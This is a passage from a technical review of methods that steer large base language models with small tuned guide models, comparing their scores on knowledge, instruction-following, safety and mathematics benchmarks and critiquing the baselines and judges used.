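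| Dates | Llama 2 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 | +13.8 | +3.0 |
| Dates | Gemma 2 | 12.5 | 30.4 | 49.9 | 69.6 | +19.5 | +19.5 |
| Dates | OLMo | 15.2 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 9.8 | +1.7 | −9.2 |
| Sport | Llama 2 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| Sport | Gemma 2 | 7.9 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 74.3 | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Sport | OLMo | 38.5 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 64.6 | +5.4 | +5.4 |

On MMLU, the large base model combined with the guide beat the guide alone by 9 to 17 points in each of three model families. For Llama 2, the combination matched the directly tuned 70B model. For the other two, it closed about 53% of the gap between the guide and the directly tuned large model. For Llama 3, whose small tuned model is much stronger, the combination beat the guide by only 1.3 points.

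Across all six tests, the combination beat the guide in 16 of 18 cases but beat both the guide and the base model in only 12. Most of its shortfalls against the stronger of the two are under 3 points and could be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50% is about 2.2 points on 1,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, nudging with Llama-2-70b scored 21.8 points higher than the guide but slightly lower than the base model alone, which scored 78.3. The clearest loss is OLMo's on dates, where the base model scored 15.2 and the combination scored 6.0. The directly tuned OLMo-7b also scored below its own base model on that test, so some of the harm from tuning may have carried over through the guide.

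The same base models score badly elsewhere for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Gemma-2-27b scored 17.7% on MMLU, below the 25% or so that guessing would earn on four-option questions.

Fei and colleagues also changed one model at a time, which gives a better indication of where the MMLU answers come from. They steered Gemma-2-27b with guides from other families:

| Guide for Gemma-2-27b | Guide's MMLU score | Combination's MMLU score |
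|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-7b-it | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 57.5 | 66.8 |

The guides' own scores differ by almost 17 points, but the combinations' scores differ by less than 3, and the weakest guide produced the highest combined score. When Llama-2-7b-chat guided Llama-2-70b, the result was 57.4, so changing only the base model changed the score by 9.6 points. In a scaling test within the Gemma 2 family, larger guides also helped only marginally, while larger base models helped a great deal. We would expect this pattern if the base model supplies the facts, but the method makes it likely anyway, because in nudging the base model writes most of the text.

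Proxy tuning, which uses the guide at every token, also shows a gain on MMLU. In a smaller comparison by Fei and colleagues, with 200 questions per test, it scored 53.0 for Llama 2, 65.0 for Gemma 2 and 34.0 for OLMo. All three scores are above the guides' scores in the table, but the samples differ, and nudging's score for Llama 2 was 6 points higher on the small sample than on the large one. The OLMo gain of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. A plain average of the two models' probabilities did worse than proxy tuning in all three families, and for OLMo it scored no better than the guide.

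In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, proxy tuning Llama-3.1-8B with a small OLMo 2 guide gained much more on MMLU. The base model scored 27.8, the guide 35.2 and the combination 59.5. The guide was only about 10 points above guessing, so most of the combination's correct answers probably depended on the larger model. The combination only tied with the guide on AlpacaEval 2, so the MMLU gain is unlikely to come from a general advantage of combining models. But the MMLU prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so better reasoning may account for part of the 24.3-point gain over the guide.

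### Getting the same facts out with a prompt

If the base model already has the knowledge, a guide may not be the only way to draw it out. Fei and colleagues tested base models without a guide, using a fixed prompt with instructions and three sample exchanges. Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b both scored higher with this prompt than with nudging on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, Llama scored 63.9 with the prompt and 57.4 with nudging, while Gemma scored 70.4 with the prompt and 66.8 with nudging. On ARC-Challenge, Llama scored 81.2 with the prompt and 75.9 with nudging, while Gemma scored 90.1 with the prompt and 88.9 with nudging.

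These figures support the view that the facts are in the large pretrained model, and they weaken the practical case for a guide on the two tests closest to school and university knowledge. The prompt was less dependable on other tests, and nudging did better than it on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and the sport questions in all three model families. The prompt led OLMo to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and OLMo scored only 3.1 on CommonsenseQA with it.

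### Guides trained on the test's own subject

The guides in the nudging experiments were general chat models. The 13B result on TriviaQA suggests that a guide trained for the particular test is harder to beat. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, report scores for all four systems with four pairs of models on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, another set of elementary science questions. They tuned the models on task data, both by updating all the weights and with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. The table shows proxy tuning's score minus the score of the fully tuned small model.

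| Small and large model | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | +3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B, versions 0.1 and 0.2 | +2.7 | −10.4 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | −2.3 | −5.2 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Proxy tuning lost to the fully tuned small model in 9 of 12 comparisons and to the LoRA-tuned small model in 6 of 12. It beat both the fully tuned small model and the untuned large model only twice, on ARC-Challenge with Llama 2 and with Mistral, each time leading the better of the two by 0.34 points. The accuracies reported for that test all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 299, so each lead is one question.

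After full tuning, the large models beat their small counterparts in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 21 points for Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge. On OpenBookQA, though, the margin was never more than 2.4 points, so any steering method has little to gain there.

These results limit the hypothesis but do not refute it. The large models were at most about 2.3 times the size of the small ones, compared with 7 to 14 times in nudging. The two Mistral models were the same size, one a newer version of the other, so the pair's heavy losses are not evidence about scale. The Mistral and DeepSeek models had also already received instruction or reasoning training, so they were not plain pretrained models.

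Training the guide separately may be part of the problem. Xie and colleagues also tested consistent proxy tuning, which adds the scale contrast to the guide's logits during training, before measuring the error, so the guide learns to correct whatever the large model gets wrong. This version beat the fully tuned small model in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both losses were with the Mistral pair. On CommonsenseQA with the DeepSeek models, it scored 87.8, compared with 82.0 for the small model and 81.6 for ordinary proxy tuning.

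Consistent proxy tuning must query the large model for every training example. The paper's own method estimates most of the large model's outputs with a statistical model fitted to a small sample, so it needs under 2% of the queries. This method also beat the small tuned model in 10 of 12 comparisons. The large models' knowledge was evidently usable in most of these comparisons, but adding a separately trained guide's logits often failed to use it.

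### When the guide has the newer facts

A small model with more recent pretraining data can contain facts that a larger model lacks. Liu and colleagues tested this case with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose reported training data ended in September 2021. The questions covered June 2022 to December 2023 and came from RealtimeQA, a regularly updated set drawn from news sites.

To make the guide, the researchers searched Google for ten articles per question and continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on them. They call this guide an "oracle" because they chose its training text to fit the test. A realistic guide would have to learn from a general collection of recent text. GPT-3.5's interface returned probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so the researchers limited the test to choosing one letter from A to D.

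| System | Accuracy on recent events |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before the update (untuned partner) | 28.4 |
| Llama-2-7B after the update (guide) | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.2 |
| Combination | 56.5 |

The paper reports a score for the guide alone, and the combination beats it by 19.3 points. The comparison with GPT-3.5 alone is more informative here, because GPT-3.5 was the stronger model despite its older training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could guess some answers or that its later instruction tuning had included newer material. Adding the guide improved on GPT-3.5's score by 2.3 points, or about 80 of the 3,531 questions, a difference they report as statistically significant.

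A weaker model can pass some new facts to a stronger one, but not many in this case. The update raised the guide's accuracy by 8.8 points, and about a quarter of that gain appeared in the combination. The guide had learned little even from articles picked for the purpose, since it was still only 12 points above guessing. The experiment did not test GPT-3.5 with the retrieved articles in its prompt, the obvious alternative for anyone who already had them.

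## Does the large base model improve instruction following, style or safety?

On factual questions, the large model often had information that the guide lacked. There is less reason to expect such an advantage on tests of instruction following, style or refusal of harmful requests, because models mostly learn these habits from tuning, which the guide has already had. If a small chat model opens and lays out a reply much as a large chat model would, the large base model can only improve the rest of the content.

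### Which tokens tuning changes

Fei and colleagues looked for where tuning makes a difference. They had large tuned models write answers, then checked how the untuned versions ranked each token the tuned models preferred. If the token fell outside the untuned model's top three, they counted the position as changed by tuning. With Llama 2 on GSM8K, the untuned model's top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but those included more than 80% of the changed ones. This is why nudging relies on uncertainty.

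They also tested whether a small tuned model could replace the large one at the changed positions. The table shows how often the large tuned model's top-ranked token was among the small tuned model's top three. Just-eval-instruct is a collection of open-ended requests.

| Tuned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
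| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that tuned models of different sizes usually make similar predictions at these positions. This is fair for Llama 2 but overstated for OLMo, whose small model missed more than half the time even when allowed three predictions. A miss doesn't necessarily make the reply worse, since "Here" and "Sure" can open equally good answers.

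The table leaves out the unchanged positions, which are the large majority and contain most of the content. The large pretrained model already ranks the right token highly at these positions, while a guide used alone has to predict it without the large model. We should therefore expect the guide alone to nearly match the combination on form, but not necessarily on content.

With nudging on just-eval-instruct, the guide supplied 15.7% of the tokens for Llama 2, 5.5% for Gemma 2 and 17.9% for OLMo. Most of these tokens were openings such as "Great", list numbers, or transitions such as "Here". In one example, a user asks whether forced password changes help security. Llama-2-70b alone replies that they are a waste of time and money, then generates a new question and answers it. With nudging, it replies that they don't help, gives reasons, recommends two-factor authentication and stops.

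Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with proxy tuning. For each token the 13B combination chose, they measured how much its probability rose over the base model alone. Among common words in TruthfulQA answers, the largest rises included "Here", "Additionally", "While", "provide" and "common", often in phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". In arithmetic, the average rise was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a step, and 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. They think this supports the view that tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge.

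These rises are all measured against the base model, so they show what the guide contributes. Measuring the large model's contribution would require counting the places where the combination's output differs from the guide's. The closest evidence is still the single cauliflower reply printed by Mitchell and colleagues, which has two marked places.

### Nudging on open-ended requests

Just-eval-instruct draws its prompts from five datasets and covers everyday requests such as coding, role-play and creative writing. Fei and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and used a separate prompt to rate safety on malicious requests. They found it best to use the guide slightly more often than they had on the standard benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 for Gemma 2 and to 0.5 for OLMo.

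They report that nudging was comparable to the tuned models on all five dimensions and far better than the base models. It was also much safer than the base models. Being comparable to tuned models doesn't establish a gain over the guide, which is itself a tuned model. The averages they print don't include the guide alone either. They compare nudging with the fixed three-example prompt for base models:

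| Average rating out of 5 | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |
| Base model with prompt | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |

On everyday requests, a large pretrained model with three examples and no guide did about as well as the large model with a guide, so a user who can run the large model may not need a guide. It remains unclear whether a user who already has the guide needs the large model for these requests. On the eleven standard benchmarks, however, nudging beat the same three-example prompt by 10 to 25 points on average.

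One request in the set, for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, shows how the two models can interfere with each other. Gemma-2-27b alone mostly follows the rule at first ("You are a young, youthful, and yippee person") but then repeats itself. The 2B guide alone writes a compliment but breaks the rule. Nudging produces "You are a helpful assistant", a line from the prompt. With OLMo, the base model is uncertain at every token, so the guide writes the whole reply, which is identical to the guide's answer alone.

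### Byte-level proxy tuning, test by test

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives the clearest comparison with the guide alone. It steered Llama-3.1-8B with a tuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its three tests depend on style to different degrees. The gains in the table are calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Test | Prompt | Gain over the base | Gain over the guide |
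|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | The instruction alone | +32.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Five worked examples | +21.3 | +24.7 |
| MMLU | A request to reason step by step | +31.7 | +24.3 |

The combination's gain over the base model is largest on AlpacaEval 2, but this is the only one of the three tests where adding the large model did not improve on the guide alone. The reported 95% margins are ±0.9 points for both the guide and the combination. If the two errors are independent, the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 1.3 points in either direction, which is much smaller than the gains on the other two tests.

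The same models and formula produced all three results, so a general failure of the method can't explain the tie. The tie fits the token evidence, because AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of replies to open-ended instructions, while the other two tests check for one correct answer. But the tie doesn't show that a larger model never helps with instructions, since the 70B Llama 2 combination beat its guide by 5.5 points on AlpacaFarm.

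### Steering a large model that is already tuned

Zhou and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2, but their large models were already tuned, so the large model alone is usually the stronger baseline. Their two guides, Zephyr and Tulu, each have 7 billion parameters. The partner they subtracted from each guide was an instruction-tuned version from just before training on human preferences, rather than a plain pretrained model, so the difference between guide and partner reflects only that last stage of tuning.

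Used alone, Zephyr and Tulu won 13.20% and 9.46% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, respectively. These are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for a judge's tendency to prefer longer replies. The last two columns are computed.

| Large model | Alone | With Zephyr | With Tulu | Gain over the stronger, Zephyr | Gain over the stronger, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.08 | 13.65 | 13.16 | +0.45 | +3.08 |
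| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.18 | 19.10 | 19.04 | +2.92 | +2.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 27.17 | 25.96 | +4.25 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.42 | 37.92 | 39.09 | +3.50 | +4.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.00 | 20.07 | 19.80 | +4.07 | +3.80 |

In nine of the ten pairings, the steered model was stronger than the guide, and the search beat the steered model by 2.9 to 4.7 points. In the tenth, Zephyr guided Llama-2-7b-chat and was the stronger of the two. The search beat Llama-2-7b-chat by 3.57 points but beat Zephyr alone by less than half a point.

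The search also samples several continuations, so it uses the large model more than generating a single answer would. This extra computation explains little of the gain, since ordinary beam search without a guide raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score only from 34.42 to 34.91. Part of the gain doesn't require steering the large model while it writes. When the large model wrote four complete answers and the small models picked one, the score rose to 36.60 with Zephyr and 35.96 with Tulu.

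Proxy tuning's formula did much worse in this setting. With Zephyr as the guide and the best of four weights, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 9.05, below both the 10.08 it scored alone and Zephyr's 13.20.

The Tulu results show that a model with a low win rate can still be a useful guide. Preference training had raised Tulu's own win rate only from 9.03 to 9.46, yet ranking candidates by the difference between the models before and after that training added 4.67 points to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Perhaps picking the better of several continuations takes less ability than writing one. A guide-only score measures whether the guide could replace the larger model, but it seems a poor predictor of how well the guide can rank.

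Zhou and colleagues also steered plain pretrained models on two narrower tasks, using a tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters as the guide. The first task was to continue film reviews positively. Each review's score was the logarithm of the odds that it was positive, according to a classifier. The guide alone averaged 4.6, which corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 and left almost no room to improve. In one printed sample, the guide's review scored 4.54, the search with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.19, and direct tuning of that larger model scored 5.40. These three scores correspond to probabilities between 98.9% and 99.5%.

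The second task, summarizing Reddit posts, depends more on content. Zhou and colleagues compare the guide with the large models only in words, reporting that three of the four pretrained models, prompted with two examples, already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2. The search improved on them further and nearly matched direct tuning, so in those three cases the combination must have beaten the guide too. Proxy tuning's formula, with a well-chosen weight, did best on sentiment where it could be applied, while the search did best on summaries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough for the sentiment task but not for summarizing.

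### What the judges reward

Most of these results are scores that a model gives to replies, and the scores reflect style as well as substance. In just-eval-instruct, GPT-4o is prompted to reward replies that are well structured, detailed and "human-like" in tone. As with answer format, rewarding style inflates the gain over the base, which can exaggerate the effect of tuning. It also leaves less weight for accuracy, where the guide and the combination are more likely to differ, so it can hide the effect of model size.

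Response length can also distort the comparison. The search with Zephyr improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct's raw win rate by 6.25 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 3.50. With Tulu, the gains were 7.63 and 4.67. Length control therefore removed around two-fifths of each gain. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct with Zephyr, however, it doubled the gain from 2.03 points to 4.07. Tulu's own preference training added 2.72 points to its raw win rate, but only 0.43 after length control.

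Controlling for length does not control for tone or formatting. The tuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters scored 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2 in the byte-level study, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.42% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Differences in set-up may explain some of this, but a test on which a 1B model scores nearly as high as a tuned 70B model probably measures little of what size provides. So the tie between the OLMo 2 guide and the combination is good evidence that the large model didn't improve the score, but weaker evidence that it didn't improve the replies.

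### Small safe models as guides

The base model can add even less to safety on harmful requests. If the guide already refuses, as the Llama 2 guide did with its 0.0% toxicity on ToxiGen, the base model can only preserve the refusal or weaken it. For example, if a guide gives a 95% probability to opening with a refusal and an untuned model gives it 5% (both numbers are invented), averaging the two gives 50%. Any benefit from the larger model must come from harmless requests, where it might recognise that a question only sounds dangerous, or give a better answer.

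Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, tested this kind of mixture with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model as the guide. The models they steered had 7 or 8 billion parameters and included medical, financial and mathematical specialists that had lost some of their caution through further training. Their method works as follows:

1. It mixes the two models' probabilities, half and half by default, and takes the three likeliest first tokens as the start of three replies.
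2. It extends each reply using the same mixture, usually for the first six tokens in all.
3. The larger model finishes all three replies alone.
4. A small judge model picks the safest.

Averaged over five steered models, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench's standard set, both collections of harmful requests. This effect came from very few tokens. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and a heavier weight on the guide, mixing in the guide for three steps raised AdvBench refusals from 30.4% to 92.7%.

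The main results don't include a score for the guide alone, so they can't show whether the larger model preserved the guide's refusals or diluted them. Some details suggest dilution. The mathematics model would start with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens. On WildJailbreak, which uses more elaborate attacks, steering lowered the finance model's refusal rate from 42.7% to 33.2%. Either the guide is weak against those attacks or the mixture lost some of the guide's refusals, and a guide-only score would show which.

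The results on harmless requests have the same gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to reject. They rose from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, but some of those refusals may have been correct. Chawla and colleagues list 450 prompts for that test, which matches the full set, and 200 of those are unsafe. They attribute the rise in unnecessary refusals to the guide, because the rate on OR-Bench-Hard stayed near 20% however they weighted the mixture. The larger model evidently did not fully correct the guide's excess caution, but without the guide's own refusal rate we can't tell whether it corrected any of it.

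A simpler baseline did almost as well as the mixture. When Llama-3.1-8B had to begin every reply with a fixed opening and had no guide, it refused 97.7% of prompts on AdvBench, against 94.4% for the mixture, and 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, against 22.3%. If a fixed opening can replace the guide, the test measures little beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. Chawla and colleagues mainly count replies that contain standard refusal phrases. On HarmBench and AdvBench together, the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 16.9% by this count, but the benchmarks' own judge classified 49.1% of its replies as safe, largely because many were incoherent. The mixture's gain over the base model is about 74 points when counting refusal phrases and 48 when using the judge.

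The reason to keep the larger model is its specialist skills. Mixing lowered the mathematics model's GSM8K score only from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The MedQA result is weak evidence that mixing preserves ability, because 13.1% would be worse than guessing on the usual multiple-choice version. We would need the guide's own accuracy on each test to judge whether the specialist was worth keeping.

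Two other methods limit how much the models mix. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses the smallest model in a family as the safety guide, but only when a risk signal stays high. The base model writes the rest. According to *SafeThinker* (2026), mixing can dilute or exclude a safety-trained model's refusal tokens when the two models disagree strongly. Its method stops mixing at those points and takes the safe model's most likely token, so the safe model alone determines the tokens that decide a refusal.

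## Does the large base model improve mathematical reasoning?

To solve a mathematics problem, a model has to work through it in steps before giving an answer, and the steps have to be correct. Tuning already teaches the guide to work in steps. The large base model might increase the share of steps that are correct.

In a sample printed by Fei and colleagues, Llama-2-70b chooses the right operations with and without nudging, but alone it gives its answer before doing the arithmetic. In the problem, Nancy takes 49 pictures at the zoo and 8 at the museum, then deletes 38. Alone, the model answers "29 pictures" and only afterwards writes out the sum, 49 + 8 − 38, with the same wrong result. With nudging, it first adds to get 57, then subtracts to get the correct answer, 19. On another problem, Gemma-2-27b alone lists "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on past 80, with nothing after any of them.

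Worked examples in the prompt can also supply the habit. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on those models, gives the untuned 27B model a GSM8K score of 74.0 with five examples. Fei and colleagues tested the same model without examples and measured 6.7 for the model alone and 74.6 when a tuned 2B model guided it. The set-ups differ, but the guide seems to have helped the large model about as much as five examples did.

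Tuning probably taught the 2B guide more than how to lay out its answers. The untuned version scored 24.3 with five examples in the prompt, while the tuned version scored 63.8 with none. The base model has less to add when the guide already gets most steps right.

### Word problems and symbolic puzzles

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on three sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP and MultiArith, and on two symbolic puzzles. One puzzle asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, and the other asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. The last two columns are computed.

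| Test | Family | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the guide | Gain over the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 46.2 | 48.5 | +20.7 | +20.7 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| GSM8K | OLMo | 18.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 14.1 | +14.0 | +5.4 |
| SVAMP | Llama 2 | 11.7 | 43.3 | 63.3 | 64.0 | +20.0 | +20.0 |
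| SVAMP | Gemma 2 | 8.3 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 86.7 | +4.7 | +4.7 |
| SVAMP | OLMo | 16.7 | 12.0 | 30.7 | 22.7 | +18.7 | +14.0 |
| MultiArith | Llama 2 | 4.4 | 62.8 | 71.1 | 63.9 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| MultiArith | Gemma 2 | 7.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MultiArith | OLMo | 35.0 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 32.8 | +36.7 | +36.1 |
| Coin flip | Llama 2 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 38.3 | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Coin flip | Gemma 2 | 7.6 | 33.9 | 42.7 | 11.3 | +8.8 | +8.8 |
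| Coin flip | OLMo | 22.4 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 44.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Last letters | Llama 2 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 38.7 | 31.3 | +31.4 | +31.4 |
| Last letters | Gemma 2 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 | +81.3 | +79.3 |
| Last letters | OLMo | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The combination beat the stronger of its two models by an average of 13.3 points on the nine word-problem comparisons and 5.3 points on the eighteen knowledge and commonsense comparisons. So the large model helped at least as much with arithmetic as with facts. With OLMo, however, the base model was stronger than the guide, so the gain over the guide overstates the benefit of combining them.

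Gemma 2's gain shrinks as the guide's score rises, and disappears on MultiArith, where the guide scored 92.2. The directly tuned model scored 99.4, so there was still room to improve. In the smaller comparison of methods, proxy tuning and a plain average of the two models' probabilities both reached 97.2 on MultiArith. The missing gain therefore seems to come from nudging itself, which uses the guide only when the base model is uncertain and so would not correct a confident mistake by the base model, even if the guide could have avoided it.

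OLMo's result on MultiArith is the most surprising of the arithmetic scores. The combination solved twice as many problems as either model alone, and more than twice as many as the directly tuned model. But the scoring checks only the last number in the reply, and the sample that Fei and colleagues print for this pair is incoherent. The problem is to find how many small gardens Emily has if she plants 29 of her 41 seeds in a big garden and 4 in each small one. The combination's reply sets 29/41 equal to 7/8, multiplies several fractions and ends with the correct answer, 3. One sample can't explain a 36-point gain, but it shows that the combination can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps.

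Changing the guide had a much larger effect than it had on questions of fact. On MMLU, three guides of very different ability took Gemma-2-27b to scores within 3 points of each other. On GSM8K the same three guides gave these results:

| Guide for Gemma-2-27b | Guide's GSM8K score | Combination's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 |

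The combinations' scores span 31 points and rank in the same order as the guides. A weak guide may lower the score more here because a wrong word can ruin a calculation in a way that it won't ruin the recall of a fact. The base model also affects the score. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the guide, Llama-2-70b scored only 46.2, 19 points less than Gemma-2-27b.

The last-letter puzzle is the clearest case of two models doing together what neither does alone. Given "Louise Mariano Laura Gerardo", Gemma-2-27b answers "eooanordo", which has nine letters instead of four. With nudging, it takes the words one at a time and correctly answers "eoao". The fixed prompt with three sample exchanges raised the base model's score from 6.7 to 62.0 without any guide, which shows that the ability was largely there already. Nudging raised the score further to 86.0, while other ways of combining the same models reached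 only 49.3 (averaging) and 25.3 (proxy tuning).

Some of the guide's failures on this puzzle could be formatting errors. Llama-3-70b-instruct scored 2.7% on it because it wrote the letters in capitals, and would have scored 94% if the scoring had ignored case. Fei and colleagues don't report whether they checked the Gemma 2 guide for similar errors, so its 4.7% may understate what it can do.

The coin results are weak evidence of reasoning. Random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50%, and only the Llama 2 combination did better, with 57.4%. The large tuned models did badly partly because they tended to reply that the coin had a 50% chance of showing tails. The combinations beat them by 19 and 31 points mostly by avoiding that reply.

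### A guide trained on the same kind of problem

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B specifically for GSM, on 7,500 problems with step-by-step solutions, and used it as the guide for proxy tuning. For comparison, they tuned the larger models directly on the same problems. The last two columns are computed.

| Base size | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the guide | Gap closed from the guide |
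|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | +3.3 | 32% |
| 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | +13.3 | 49% |

This guide scores 17.6 points higher than the chat model that guided the same base models earlier. The 13B model still added about as much to it as to the chat guide (3.4 points), and the 70B model added more than the 9.0 points it had added to the chat guide. Training on the task also raised the ceiling at 70B from 51.8 to 67.9, so a large model still had plenty of room to improve on the guide. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the gain over this guide is less than two standard errors at 13B and nearly seven at 70B.

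Here it is unusually clear that the guide supplied the answer format and the scale contrast supplied the extra correct answers. The training solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, and more than 99.7% of the combinations' replies did the same, although only the guide had learned this convention.

The guide's training mattered more than the large model for choosing between systems. The GSM-trained 7B model alone scored 40.6, while the 70B model with the general chat guide scored 32.0.

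### Long reasoning with a small guide

More recent models learn to write much longer solutions, in which they try different approaches, check results and go back to fix mistakes. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa et al., 2025) tested whether a small model of this kind can guide a large one to do the same. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses proxy tuning's formula with a weight of 1. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B. The guide was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model 21 times smaller that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions written by that stronger model.

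The evaluation used six benchmarks. Four contain competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the hardest level of MATH-500). The other two are GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level science questions, and a sample of 200 coding problems from LiveCodeBench. Each system answered every question eight times, and the scores are averages over those attempts. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, which can cut long solutions short. The directly tuned model is Qwen2.5-32B after the same kind of distillation as the guide, on 800,000 examples.

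| Test | Base model | Guide | Combination | Directly tuned | Gain over the base | Gain over the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | +7.9 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 | +10.9 | +0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | +5.0 | +11.0 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 | +10.6 | +7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | +4.9 | +12.9 |
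| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 | +5.8 | +17.9 |

The base model did better on AMC, science and code, and the guide did better on the other three tests. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues handle this well by highlighting in their table the gain over whichever model did better on each test. That gain averages 5.0 points, compared with 7.5 over the base model and 9.4 over the guide. Their abstract gives only the gain over the base model, as a relative improvement of 21.5%.

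The choice of baseline matters most on AIME 2025, where the combination's gain over the base model is the largest of the six tests and its gain over the guide is the smallest. Each AIME score is based on 240 answers, from eight attempts at each of the year's 30 problems. On AIME 2025 the combination got 46 right and the guide alone got 45. On AIME 2024 the combination got 54 right and the guide got 39. Even that difference is less than two standard errors if all 240 answers are treated as independent, and repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. The larger tests give stronger evidence that the combination beats both models.

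ThinkLogit still fell well short of direct tuning. Averaged over the six tests, it closed 30% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one. It closed 35% of the gap between the guide and the directly tuned model, because the guide's average was lower than the base model's. By contrast, untuned base models that can't follow the prompt usually score lower than the guide.

Length alone doesn't explain the gains. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues counted words associated with checking, backtracking and trying alternatives. The large base model rarely used them, while the guide alone and the two models combined used them often. They also made the large model write more without a guide, by replacing the end of its answer with "Wait" or by showing it one long solution in the prompt. Both methods produced longer answers but generally lower accuracy.

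One variant of the method first trains the guide on 10,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Each pair has a correct solution from one model and an incorrect one from the other, and the training favours the correct one. With this guide, the combination of guide and base model improved to 21.7 on AIME 2025 and 58.5 on level 5 of MATH-500, but fell from 54.1 to 52.4 on code. The main table doesn't include a score for the retrained guide alone, so part of the improvement may come from the guide rather than the combination.

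The researchers report that training the guide on its own correct solutions made it a stronger solver when used alone, but the combination's AMC score fell from 62.2 to 55.6. As with Tulu, the guide's solo score was a poor predictor of its value in combination.

### Does the base model already have the steps?

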